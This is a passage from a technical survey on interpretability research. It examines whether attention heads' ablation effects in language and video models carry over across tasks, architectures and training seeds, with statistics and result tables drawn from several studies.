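One or two sentences can settle some claims that aren't about an average. If ablating a head on one sentence lowers the logit difference by 2, then the head *can* affect the model's preference by that much, and no further sentence could refute this. A counterexample can also refute a general claim. The pair of sentences from Wu and colleagues shows that a verb-agreement circuit found on one sentence doesn't always work on another. A single sentence on which the model still prefers Mary by the usual margin without head 9.9 would disprove the claim that the model always needs this head, though the head could still matter on most sentences.

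A few prompts that all give the same result are weak evidence about prompts in general. Suppose ablating a head lowers the logit difference on five out of five independent prompts. If ablation had this effect on only 55% of prompts in the population, this result would still occur about one time in twenty, since $0.55^5\approx0.05$. At the conventional 5% level, five prompts therefore rule out only shares below about 55%. With 20 out of 20 this lower limit rises to 86%, and with 100 out of 100 to 97%. If the five prompts are one sentence with five pairs of names, even 55% may be too high, because the calculation assumes independent prompts.

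## Does a head that matters on one task matter in the same way on another?

Testing a head on one task does not establish what it does on another, no matter how many independent prompts a researcher uses. Its effect may be larger or smaller on the second task, or it may change sign, so that removing a head that helped on the first task improves performance on the second. An ablation effect that changes in this way is *task-contingent*. Names like "name mover" make such changes easy to overlook, because they describe a head by its role in one task and researchers tend to keep using them when they study the head in another.

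### Writers and cancellers

A model can often infer a rule from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Earlier work had linked this ability to *function-vector heads*. Adding their average output on a task to the residual stream can make a model do that task without any examples. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, asked whether heads of this kind all push towards the right answer. (This is a different Wang from the first author of the indirect object study.)

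Each prompt contains four labelled pairs of digits and then an unlabelled pair, as in "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,". In this example a sum above 7 gets the label A, so the answer is A. In the *hierarchical* task, the rule compares the digits or their sum with a threshold, or compares the digits with each other. In the *modular* task, the label depends on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Wang ran both tasks on Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, and measured the logit difference between the right and wrong labels.

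Wang selected the heads on separate prompts from those used for the final test. The first 192 prompts produced a shortlist of 20 to 30 heads per setting, whose direct contributions either depended on the example labels or were simply large. Wang then made 200 pairs of prompts that ended in the same query but demonstrated different rules. For each pair $i$, Wang patched head $h$'s direct contribution from the first prompt into the run on the second and computed

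$$d_h=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{R_i^{\text{patched}}-R_i^{\text{second}}}{R_i^{\text{first}}-R_i^{\text{second}}}$$

Here $R$ is the logit difference, with the same label treated as correct for both members of a pair. $n$ is the number of pairs where changing the rule moved $R$ by more than 0.5 in the expected direction. Heads with a statistically reliable $d_h$ are *writers* if it is at least 0.05 and *cancellers* if it is −0.05 or below. Across the six settings there were 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head twice if it qualified on both tasks.

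Wang then kept these groups fixed and zero-ablated them on 500 new prompts per setting. The table gives the change in logit difference, so a negative number means the heads had supported the right label.

| Task and model | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without cancellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% | 61.4% |
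| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% | 60.0% |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% | 65.4% |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% | 59.0% |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% | 58.2% |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% | 59.8% |

In the first row, removing all 14 heads leaves the average logit difference unchanged because the two groups contribute about equally in opposite directions. A researcher who ablated only the whole set would have concluded that it did nothing. The joint effect is within 0.09 of the sum of the separate effects in every setting, so self-repair isn't needed to explain the null result.

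How closely the separate effects cancel depends on the replacement, though. With mean ablation, the three figures in the first row become −0.34, +0.29 and −0.17, and the confidence interval for the last one excludes zero. The signs of the separate effects were the same for both replacements in all six settings.

The accuracy gains are harder to interpret. If the digits and rules are drawn uniformly, the label for "condition not met" is right on about 61% of hierarchical prompts and 71% of modular ones, so a model that always gave this label would match or beat every intact model in the table. An ablation that only shifted the model towards this label would then raise both accuracy and the average logit difference. Wang's selection partly controls for this, because a head that always favours the same label by the same amount has a $d_h$ of zero. The final ablations don't control for it. On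 the modular task in the 1B model, removing the writers lowered accuracy to 31.2% with zero ablation and raised it to 63.4% with mean ablation. Reporting results separately for prompts with answer A and prompts with answer B would show how much of these changes comes from a shift in label preference.

Ranking heads by the size of their effects, ignoring sign, would mix up the groups. Wang listed the 20 heads with the largest mean-ablation effects in each setting. Across the three models, the lists for the hierarchical task included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. The lists for the modular task included 16 of the 27 writers but only 1 of the 13 cancellers. Studying only these top-ranked heads would therefore have meant studying mostly heads that work against the right answer on the hierarchical task, and mostly heads that favor it on the modular task.

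### Testing the same heads on other tasks

Wang first applied each task's groups of heads to the other task. In all three models and both directions, removing the cancellers still raised the logit difference, by 0.10 to 0.33, and removing the writers still lowered it, by 0.26 to 0.79. This is a fairly easy test because the tasks share a format and labels, and the groups overlap. For example, in Pythia-410M, all three modular cancellers are also hierarchical cancellers.

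A harder test used antonyms and capital cities, again with four examples per prompt but only in Pythia-410M. Removing either group of cancellers raised the logit of the right capital, by 0.14 and 0.23. On antonyms, removing the modular cancellers barely changed the logit of the right answer (+0.03), but removing the hierarchical cancellers lowered it by 1.56, so the hierarchical heads, which had worked against the right label, appeared to support the right antonym.

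The six hierarchical cancellers are the three modular ones plus heads 10.8, 13.1 and 19.15. Ablating the three modular cancellers together has almost no effect on antonyms, so the fall of 1.56 must depend on the three added heads, either alone or in combination with the modular ones. Wang also ablated head 11.4, the canceller with the most negative direct contribution on both rule tasks, and the antonym logit fell by only 0.07.

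The measurement also changed with the task, as Wang acknowledges. On the rule tasks, Wang compared two labels, but on antonyms and capitals Wang measured the raw logit of the right answer, which can fall without changing the model's prediction. The reversal is promising evidence of a change of role, but someone would need to repeat the antonym test with a log-probability, or with a contrast such as "cold" against "hot", to establish it.

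### Four tasks in three models

In a study of pattern selectivity, Xu tested whether the same kinds of heads matter in different models that can do the same tasks, using Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Xu grouped heads by what they attend to, mean-ablated each group, and compared the damage with that from ablating random heads in the same layers. The changes in accuracy on the indirect object task, in percentage points, were as follows.

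| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Resemble name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Resemble S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The group whose removal does the most damage differs from model to model. Removing one group at a time also misses some effects. In Pythia, the name movers evidently matter once the S-inhibition heads are gone. Removing the name movers alone helps a little, and removing the S-inhibition heads alone lowers the score by 33 points. Removing both lowers it by 53 points and moves the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47, so the wrong name gets the higher logit.

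Xu added three more tasks: the greater-than task, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and *variable binding*, where the prompt describes two people who live in different cities and the model must output the city where one of them lives. The next table shows the group of heads that Xu identifies as most important for each task. "Task-specific" heads are those whose attention pattern fits the task, such as heads that attend to the starting year in the greater-than task.

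| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Previous-token, −82 | S-inhibition, −32 | Name movers, −18 |
| Greater-than | Task-specific, −69 | Task-specific, −1 (margin only) | Previous-token, −6 |
| Sequences | Task-specific, −38 | Task-specific, −81 | Previous-token, −58 |
| Variable binding | Task-specific after filtering, −16 | Previous-token, −32 | Previous-token, −38 |

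According to Xu, no two of the twelve cells share the same kind of head at a comparable effect size, though the last two cells of the bottom row come close. So a researcher can't assume that the heads that matter for a task in one model have counterparts that matter equally in another. Why they differ is unclear, because the three models differ in training data, architecture and tokenizer, and Xu had one training run of each.

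Ablating the five heads in Pythia that attended most selectively to the right city raised its accuracy on variable binding from 49.0% to 86.4%, though Xu had expected it to fall. Ablating any one of the five alone raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points. The gain can't come only from the model producing cities instead of other words, because the right city also outscored the wrong one more often. It did so on 73.2% of prompts before the ablation and on at least 86.4% afterwards, since it had the highest logit of all tokens on 86.4%.

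Xu attributes this to four of the five heads being mainly *attention sinks*, which direct most of their attention to the first token whatever the text contains. On this account, their output competes with the real computation, and their modest attention to the cities is incidental. When Xu excluded attention sinks and ablated the next five heads instead, accuracy fell by 16 points. But the same filter didn't work in OLMo, where all five original heads were attention sinks. Three of them helped the task, one hurt it and one had no effect, while ablating the five replacements changed almost nothing. Being an attention sink therefore doesn't predict whether a head helps or hurts.

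Two of the five harmful heads, 8.7 and 12.1, are also among Pythia's S-inhibition heads, whose removal lowered performance on the indirect object task by 33 points. This overlap suggests another explanation. The repeated name is the wrong answer in the indirect object task, but in variable binding it marks the right one, because the model must find the city that goes with it. Heads that steer later computation away from whatever belongs to a repeated name would help on the first task and hurt on the second. This is a guess, but one could test it by replacing only the information about repetition, as the original indirect object study did.

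Head 8.5 is another of the five harmful heads, but it also belongs to the groups whose removal reduced performance by 69 points on greater-than and 38 points on sequences. Because whole groups were removed, these drops don't establish that 8.5 itself helps on either task. They do show that it would be risky to label it an interfering head based on variable binding alone.

### Five possible outcomes

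Xu sorts the results into five categories, which apply to a group of heads on one task in one model.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primary cause | Removing the group has the largest effect found, at least three times that of random heads | Previous-token heads in Pythia, indirect object |
| Secondary cause | The effect is clear, but another group has a larger one | S-inhibition heads in Pythia, indirect object |
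| Correlate | The heads have the expected attention pattern, but the model doesn't need them | Name movers in Pythia, indirect object |
| Interferer | The model does better without the heads | The five heads in Pythia, variable binding |
| Null | The effect is no larger than for random heads | S-inhibition heads in OLMoE, indirect object, by accuracy |

The categories are useful because many papers report only whether they found a circuit, but their boundaries are loose. Xu lists OLMo's name movers as a secondary cause, although their effect is only 1.8 times that of random heads, and the interferer category has only one clear case. A group's category can also depend on the metric. For example, OLMoE's S-inhibition heads matter for the logit difference but not for accuracy.

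Xu also proposes an explanation for the last column of the grid. OLMoE is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through 8 of 64 alternative MLPs in a layer, and Xu suggests that such models build more complex abilities on top of heads that attend to the previous token, unless the task directly requires another attention pattern, as copying a name does. Perhaps sparse routing makes it more valuable to have a stable way of passing information between positions.

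The evidence is thin, as Xu says, because it comes from one mixture-of-experts model and one of the three supporting tasks contributes little. On that task, greater-than, removing the previous-token heads lowered OLMoE's score by 6.0 points and removing the task-specific heads lowered it by 4.6, a difference of seven prompts in 500. Logit difference gives the opposite order, falling by 2.21 without the previous-token heads and by 2.33 without the task-specific heads. Previous-token heads are also the most important group in one of the four tasks for each of the two ordinary models. Researchers could use the exception for tasks that call for another pattern to explain away many unfavourable results, unless they decide beforehand which tasks qualify. Xu names Mixtral and DBRX, two other mixture-of-experts models, as the next ones to test. Training such a model on Pythia's data would help to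 separate the effects of architecture and data.

### Copy suppression: harmful on the task, helpful overall

A head that lowers the right answer's logit on one task may still be useful on other text. The best-understood case is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied it on ordinary web text and found that most of its effect is copy suppression, meaning that it lowers the logit of a token that earlier layers predict and that has already occurred in the text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour another "love". Head 10.7 lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

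To test how much of the head's behaviour this describes, McDougall and colleagues kept only its attention to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' logits. They removed the rest and compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect. The reduced head preserved 76.9% of the original's effect, measured by KL divergence.

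A little calculus shows why one operation can help in general and hurt on a particular task. Suppose that the model gives token $t$ probability $p$ in some kind of context, and that $t$ really comes next with frequency $q$. The expected loss $L$ then changes with the token's logit at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t}=p-q$$

Lowering the logit reduces the loss whenever the model is overconfident about $t$, meaning $p$ is greater than $q$. If the model assigns a repeated word a probability of 60% and the word follows only 40% of the time, lowering the logit by 0.1 reduces the expected loss by about 0.02. But an indirect object probe always counts "Mary" as the right answer, so $q$ is in effect 1 and lowering the logit for "Mary" can only increase the loss.

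McDougall and colleagues found some direct support for this. They measured each head's direct effect on the model's overconfidence, and 10.7 clearly reduces it, while most heads increase it. (They also write that removing this effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. That is the opposite of what their measurements imply, so it is probably a slip.)

 McDougall and colleagues leave open why such heads form. Restraining overconfidence is one possibility, and correcting crude copying by earlier layers is another.

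If the account is right, it should predict the head's effect on other tasks. Suppose the head lowers the logit of some copied token $t$ by $s$. Its direct contribution to the logit difference is $-s$ if $t$ is the correct token, $+s$ if $t$ is the designated wrong token, and zero otherwise. The head should therefore help on tasks where the copied token is the designated wrong one.

*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes a task in which the prompt contains a false statement and the model can either repeat it or recall the fact. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the two negative name movers, supply about 70% of the support that individual heads give to the fact over the false answer. The three name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, promote the false answer. Each group's effect on the correct answer is the reverse of its effect in the indirect object task, although the heads apparently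 perform the same operation in both. These figures are contributions to the logits, not ablation effects, so they leave out any response by later layers.

Copy suppression may also explain some of Wang's cancellers. Nearly all of head 11.4's negative contribution comes from the positions of the example labels, which we would expect if it suppresses a label that earlier heads copied. But on the capitals prompts, the cancellers still lowered the right capital's logit, even though that capital usually doesn't occur earlier in the prompt.

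### Heads that several tasks share

In other studies, some heads play the same role in different tasks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the indirect object task with a task about coloured objects in GPT-2 medium. In the coloured objects task, the model reads a list such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must give the colour of one of them. Of the 32 heads in the circuit for this task, 25 (78%) also belonged to the indirect object circuit. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy an answer from the prompt.

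The two tasks differ mainly in the role of the inhibition heads. On the indirect object task, these heads reduce the copying heads' attention to the wrong name. On coloured objects they are also active, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. Replacing their outputs with those from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1–3%, so they were slightly harmful.

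Merullo and colleagues then forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend only to the wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new errors. Part of this gain is unsurprising, because the negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, and the researchers had directed it to the wrong answers. The result of redirecting only the inhibition heads is more informative. It raised accuracy to 81.5% and made the copying heads attend less to the wrong colours, which is the same effect that inhibition heads have on the indirect object task. So the connection between the two kinds of head works the same way on both tasks, and the harm came from the signal that the inhibition heads received.

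A large overlap between two tasks' circuits doesn't by itself show that the tasks share a method. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of heads and MLPs from five models for six tasks, ranging from addition to science questions. When they used one common attribution method, ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as ablating the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. Under the first method, the circuits of different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, although the tasks had little in common.

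Most of that overlap was in MLPs rather than attention heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits were MLPs. Of the three shared heads, one was an attention sink and the other two attended to relevant words whatever the task. So some heads matter on many tasks because every task depends on them, and Li and Subramani rightly ask researchers to compare any overlap they find with the overlap between unrelated tasks. Merullo and colleagues offer a partial comparison, in which the known greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small shares almost nothing with the indirect object circuit.

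Work on in-context learning suggests that whether tasks share a head depends on which part of the task the head performs. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the heads that recognise what kind of answer the examples call for were largely the same across datasets, while the heads that learn how inputs map to answers varied substantially. When the researchers took the top 3% of recognition heads from a sentiment dataset and ablated them on six others, accuracy in Llama models fell to near zero on three of the six. This is well below chance, so the models had probably stopped choosing among the permitted answers.

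Similar sharing occurs outside language. In *Beyond Head Importance*, Yang, Liu and Nie (2026) studied four video transformers with 384 heads each. They ran 3,000 trials on each model, mean-ablating a random quarter of the heads each time, and scored each head by the average drop in accuracy when it was ablated. They ranked the heads by their scores on action recognition, then removed the top quarter and tested the models on four tasks.

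| Model | Actions | Objects | Direction of motion | Success of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | −34.3 | −30.6 | −31.1 | −19.3 |
| VideoMAE | −25.7 | −51.6 | −10.0 | −11.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | −27.9 | −26.6 | −20.7 | −16.1 |
| VideoMAE V2 | −23.9 | −11.1 | −8.9 | −6.1 |

When Yang and colleagues ranked the heads separately on actions and objects, the top quarters of the two rankings shared 34 to 57 of their 96 heads, compared with 24 expected by chance. The rank correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.61, so the rankings agreed only partially. The important heads also helped keep the model's internal representations of different videos distinct. Losing that distinctness would damage almost any video task, so these heads can matter on many tasks without necessarily having the same specific role in each.

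In the more speculative *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) trained small interfaces that let part of the language model Gemma 4 31B handle tasks such as copying bit strings and binary addition. Four heads that attended to matching words in English text were also among the most important on these tasks, more often than chance would predict. But retrained interfaces seemed to rely on different heads, so this is weak evidence that any particular head has a general role.

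### Three readings of a sign change

When removing a head hurts one task and helps another, at least three explanations are possible. They predict different results in further experiments.

| Reading | What happens | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| One computation, different consequences | The head follows the same rule on both tasks, but the token it raises or lowers is right on one and wrong on the other | State the rule and predict the sign on a new task before ablating |
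| Several functions in one head | The head reads or writes different things on the two tasks | Remove one part of its output and see whether only one task changes |
| General disruption | The ablation disturbs the model in a way that happens to cost accuracy on one task and gain it on the other | Ablate other heads that change the output distribution equally and see whether the same pattern appears |

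Head 10.7 is the best example of a head that does the same computation on different tasks but with different effects. The rule describing it was derived from ordinary text, and it gives the correct sign for the head's effect on both indirect objects and false statements. The inhibition heads in GPT-2 medium are probably another example, since redirecting their attention was enough to make them useful again.

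The evidence that one head can have several functions is less direct. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that a head used by several tasks often produces distinct outputs for each, while heads shared between two ways of prompting the same task, which made up 73% on average, produced the same outputs. But one rule can still produce different outputs, as when a copying head writes "Mary" on one prompt and "blue" on another. To show that a head has two functions, a researcher has to separate them, for example by removing what the head reads from one set of positions while leaving the rest. The unexplained 23% of head 10.7's effect might come from a second function or from an imperfect description of the first.

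Researchers suspect general disruption too rarely as a cause of ablation effects, especially where the intact model performs badly. Removing OLMoE's eight previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 58 points on sequences and 38 on variable binding but raised it by 26 on indirect objects. On the indirect-object task, OLMoE often ranks some other token above both names, so the ablation could have raised accuracy just by making such tokens less likely, without improving the choice between the names. Comparing both names' log-probabilities before and after the ablation would show whether this happened. Testing on a second task also helps to detect unspecific damage, and Huang used arithmetic this way to check heads selected for copying.

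A head's effect can even change sign while the task stays the same. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) gave every head in four Llama 3 models an adjustable gate between 0 (off) and 1 (on), and trained the gates to make the correct text more likely. They repeated this with slight pressure to open the gates and with slight pressure to close them. They classed heads that stayed on despite pressure to close as facilitating, and heads that stayed off despite pressure to open as interfering.

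Across ten fits with different random seeds for the gates, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering at least once, but on grammar tasks fewer than 2% were facilitating every time. The weights and data were the same in every fit, and only the settings of the other gates differed. Nam and colleagues conclude that a head may help or hurt depending on which other heads are active.

A head's effect is harder to compare across tasks because a different prompt also changes what the other heads do. Wang's hierarchical cancellers could support antonyms because their own computation has a different effect there, or because the heads around them respond differently. Measuring their direct contributions on antonyms, with later layers held fixed, would be a first step towards distinguishing these explanations. If the direct contributions are still negative, the support must come from how later layers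 use what the cancellers write.

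## Would another training run produce the same heads?

A head's effect can change with the task even when its weights stay the same, and retraining changes the weights too. If OpenAI had trained GPT-2 small again from different random initial weights, the new model would probably have identified indirect objects about as well. We can't tell from the published model alone whether it would also have had three name movers, whether they would have been in layers 9 and 10, or whether ablating them would again have lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

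### Five things that might recur

"The same heads" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

| What might recur | The claim for name movers | What to compare across models |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Retrained models also prefer the right name | Logit differences of the intact models |
| Type of head | They also have heads that copy the name they attend to | What heads attend to and what they write |
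| Layer | Those heads are in the last quarter of the network | The depth of heads of that type |
| Index | One of them is head 9.9 | Nothing useful, since the order of heads in a layer is arbitrary |
| Effect size | Ablating them lowers the logit difference by a similar amount | The same ablation on the same prompts |

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", and all six gave the right answer the higher logit at least 98% of the time. They then swapped the two numbers and patched head outputs from one version of the prompt into the other. In each of four Qwen models, one or two heads in a single layer stood out. Those layers are 61–67% of the way through the network, so both the type of head and its relative depth recurred across the four models.

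The effect sizes differed between models. In Qwen2.5-3B, an earlier head feeds the two comparison heads, and patching those two connections restored 0.14 and 0.10 of the logit difference. In Qwen3-1.7B, the corresponding figures were 0.25 and 0.15. In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, even the type of mechanism differed. Information about the answer appeared much earlier, and many components carried it.

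These models differ in size, training data and seed, so we can't tell from comparing them which of the three made the difference. The same is true of *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), which reports name movers, copy-suppression heads and heads that continue sequences in models of several sizes. To isolate the effect of the seed, someone has to train the same architecture on the same data again with a different seed.

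### Matching heads across 1,210 models

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied repeated training runs of 26 model configurations. They trained 50 copies of each of 24 small models, which had two, four or eight layers. The other two configurations were versions of GPT-2 small, with five copies each.

Since head indices are arbitrary, they matched heads by attention pattern. Let $A_i^m(p)$ be the matrix of attention weights of head $i$ in training run $m$ on prompt $p$. For each head, they looked for the most similar head in the same layer of every other run, and averaged over the $N-1$ other runs:

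$$S_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\;\max_j\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\big(A_i^m(p),\,A_j^n(p)\big)$$

$P$ is a set of 100 prompts, and the cosine is 1 when two patterns are identical up to scale. Counting layers from one, the average score in a model with eight layers of eight heads fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again. Across the models with eight or twelve layers, the least stable layer was usually 40–80% of the way through the model.

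Allowing a match in any layer raised the scores only slightly, and most of the best matches still came from the same depth. The best match for a middle-layer head was more often in a neighbouring layer.

A score of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the heads recur, because two heads can score high even when they attend to different words after the first token. If both put 80% of their attention on the first token and each puts the other 20% on a different word, their cosine is $0.64/0.68\approx0.94$. The score also depends on the prompts. Bali and colleagues found that it dropped sharply as they lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens.

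Several heads in one run can also match the same head in another. If one run has three heads that attend to the previous token and another has only one, all three can match it with a high score. This makes the dip in the middle layers harder to interpret. Bali and colleagues also compared heads within a single model and found that heads in early and late layers resemble their neighbours, while those in middle layers are more distinct. In a layer where all the heads look alike, nearly any head in another run is a good match. Some of the dip may therefore reflect greater variety in the middle layers rather than less reproducible training. It would help to know how much better a head matches its counterpart in another run than the other heads in its own layer.

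### Weight decay

Half of the configurations used the optimiser Adam and half used AdamW, a variant with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. With AdamW, heads matched better across runs in all the attention-only models and in the deeper models with MLPs, and the models predicted text about as well as with Adam. The gains were small in two- and four-layer models with MLPs.

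For the small models, this is a fair test of weight decay because the other listed training settings were the same. The GPT-2 small runs don't isolate weight decay, since they also differed in learning rate (0.00005 with Adam, 0.0001 with AdamW). Either change could have made those heads more stable, and there were only five runs of each version.

Bali and colleagues suspect that weights which grow without restraint make heads diverge. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is uneven. They report that layers with larger query weights (the weights that help determine where a head attends) tend to be less stable, based on a correlation across layers computed separately for each configuration. A two-layer model provides only two points, so its correlation has to be 1 or −1. In the eight-layer models, the correlation ranged from −0.84 to −0.03.

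A claim about "models trained this way" has to specify the optimiser, because a head that reappears reliably with weight decay may not reappear without it, even if both kinds of model reach the same loss.

### Similar attention, different effects

An attention pattern shows where a head reads, but the head's effect on the logits also depends on what it writes. In layer 10 of GPT-2 small, for example, name mover 10.0 and negative name mover 10.7 both attend to names, but 10.0 raises those names' logits and 10.7 lowers them. A method that matches heads across training runs by attention pattern could therefore pair 10.0 with the other run's counterpart of 10.7, and the paired heads would have ablation effects of opposite sign.

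Two heads that read and write the same things can have different ablation effects, because the rest of the network may compensate for one but not the other. For example, two training runs could produce equally strong name movers but different backup heads.

Bali and colleagues ablated heads, but only in one run of each configuration. They zeroed each head, measured how much worse the model predicted text, and correlated this damage with the head's stability. The correlations were small and noisy, but they tended to become more negative with depth. In later layers, the less stable heads were, if anything, the more important ones, so the heads that matter may not be the ones that recur. Because they didn't ablate the matching heads in the other runs, their results don't show whether matched heads have equal effects.

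They also found the residual stream more stable across runs than the heads that write to it, which could explain how models with different heads behave alike. But they measured the two differently. The score for the residual stream reflects whether two models represent the same prompts as similar to one another, and 0.9 on that scale isn't necessarily more agreement than a cosine of 0.7.

### Six runs of a retrieval model

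Xu (2026) came closer to comparing ablation effects across seeds in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on simple stories mixed with passages in which a secret code appears and must later be recalled. The model has eight layers of 16 heads, and it learned to retrieve the code in all six runs.

To find the heads responsible, Xu measured how varied each head's output was at the position of the question. A head that outputs nearly the same vector every time scores close to 1, and one whose output changes with the codeword scores higher. In the run with seed 42, the scores of four heads in layer 0 rose from about 2 to more than 20 while the model was learning the task. Xu then zeroed those heads in a later checkpoint.

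| Heads removed, seed 42 | Retrieval accuracy | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 1.706 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.14 and 0.15 | 0.151 | 1.823 |
| 0.15 alone | 0.596 | 1.725 |
| Four other heads in layer 0 | 0.847 | 1.802 |
| All 16 heads in layer 0 | 0.129 | 3.963 |

In this run, there is strong evidence that the four heads are involved in retrieval. Removing four other heads from the same layer hurt performance on ordinary text almost as much as removing these four, but did not hurt retrieval. These four heads also attend 42 to 95 times as much to the place where the story states the code as to an average position.

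The same measure picked out different heads in each of the other runs.

| Seed | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 3, 6, 14, 15 | | | |
| 271 | | | 1, 10 | 9, 15 |
| 149 | | | 2, 5, 6, 7 | 13 |
| 256 | | 10 | 2, 4 | 6, 13 |
| 123 | | 5 | 5, 11 | 2, 4, 13 |
| 314 | | 7, 14, 15 | | 0, 5 |

Head 7.13 appears in three runs, probably by chance. If each run's heads in layer 7 were picked at random, some head would appear in at least three runs nearly a quarter of the time.

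Xu prints ablation results for only one other run, seed 271, at a point where its accuracy was 0.526.

| Heads removed, seed 271 | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.526 |
| Its own four (6.1, 6.10, 7.9, 7.15) | 0.273 |
| Seed 42's four (0.3, 0.6, 0.14, 0.15) | 0.251 |
| Random heads from layers 6 and 7 | 0.518 |

In the same paper's table, removing seed 42's heads from seed 271's model did slightly more damage than removing that model's own heads. This contradicts a figure caption, which says that removing one seed's heads from another seed's model has no effect. Xu concludes, in line with the table, that both runs use the same four heads in layer 0 and that seed 271 also uses some later heads.

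Two independently initialised networks would be very unlikely to settle on the same four heads, because there are 1,820 ways to choose four heads out of 16 and nothing should make both networks favour the same set. If the two runs had started from the same weights and differed only in the order of the data, the heads might well have kept their positions, but Xu doesn't describe such a setup.

A less interesting explanation is that removing any four heads from layer 0 hurts this model, since every later layer reads what layer 0 writes. The random heads in the table come from layers 6 and 7, so they can't rule this out. Removing random layer-0 heads didn't harm retrieval in seed 42, which counts somewhat against the explanation, but the second model had only half learned the task and may have been more fragile. Xu's study of pattern selectivity found such fragility in OLMo 1B, where removing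 five random layer-0 heads lowered accuracy on sequences by 57.5 percentage points on average. Settling the question would require removing several random sets of four layer-0 heads from the seed 271 model. If accuracy usually fell to about 0.25, seed 42's heads would have no special role there.

However this turns out, the two runs differ in the later layers. Removing the four late heads cut accuracy in seed 271 by about half, while removing the same four from seed 42 changed nothing. Even removing all 32 heads in layers 6 and 7 of seed 42 lowered accuracy only from 0.843 to 0.826. The two runs do the same task in different parts of the network. A possible explanation is that a head in layer 0 can find a code by recognising the word itself, since the codes come from a fixed list of 512 words, whereas a later head can also use the sentence around it.

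Xu also suggests that seed 271's wider circuit makes it better at harder retrieval problems, which have longer gaps and distracting words. Seed 271 scored 0.66 on these and seed 42 scored 0.33. But seed 42's own score on them fell from 0.939 early in training to 0.221 later, and its layer-0 heads were essential to ordinary retrieval at both points, so the circuit's location can't explain the drop.

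### One head in five agents

Effect sizes can vary between runs even when the head doesn't change. Bektursun placed a single layer of Gemma 4 31B inside an agent for a simulated robot task with cubes, and trained only the parts around the layer, keeping Gemma's weights frozen. In the first agent tested, zeroing head 26.28 lowered the success rate from 63.3% (19 of 30 attempts) to 10.0% (3 of 30). Zeroing a comparison head in the same layer lowered it to 46.7% (14 of 30). The first drop is 3.2 times the second, although 30 attempts per condition is a small sample.

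Bektursun then ran the comparison on agents from five training seeds. Ablating the head did more damage than ablating the comparison head in all five, but the ratio ranged from 1.17 to 3.20 and averaged 1.82. The 3.20 came from the first agent. Without it, the average is $(5\times1.82-3.20)/4\approx1.48$.

The other four seeds reproduced the direction of the first result but not its size. This often happens when a researcher follows up a striking result, because a result is more likely to be striking if chance has inflated it. Bektursun acknowledges that the first seed is at the upper end. The statistical test includes that seed, and its p-value of 0.039 counts only differences in the expected direction. Without the first seed, all four remaining results would fall in the expected direction by chance one time in 16.

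In an earlier experiment, the agent trained with seed 2024, one of the five seeds, peaked at 24% success and then collapsed to zero. Ablation cannot lower a success rate of zero, so the ratio for this seed must come from an earlier checkpoint or from a new run that went better.

Because Gemma was frozen, head 26.28 was the same head in every agent, so its index can be compared across them. We can use the five seeds to measure how much different agents depend on that head, but not to learn whether Google would get such a head if it trained Gemma again.

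### Two models called GPT-2

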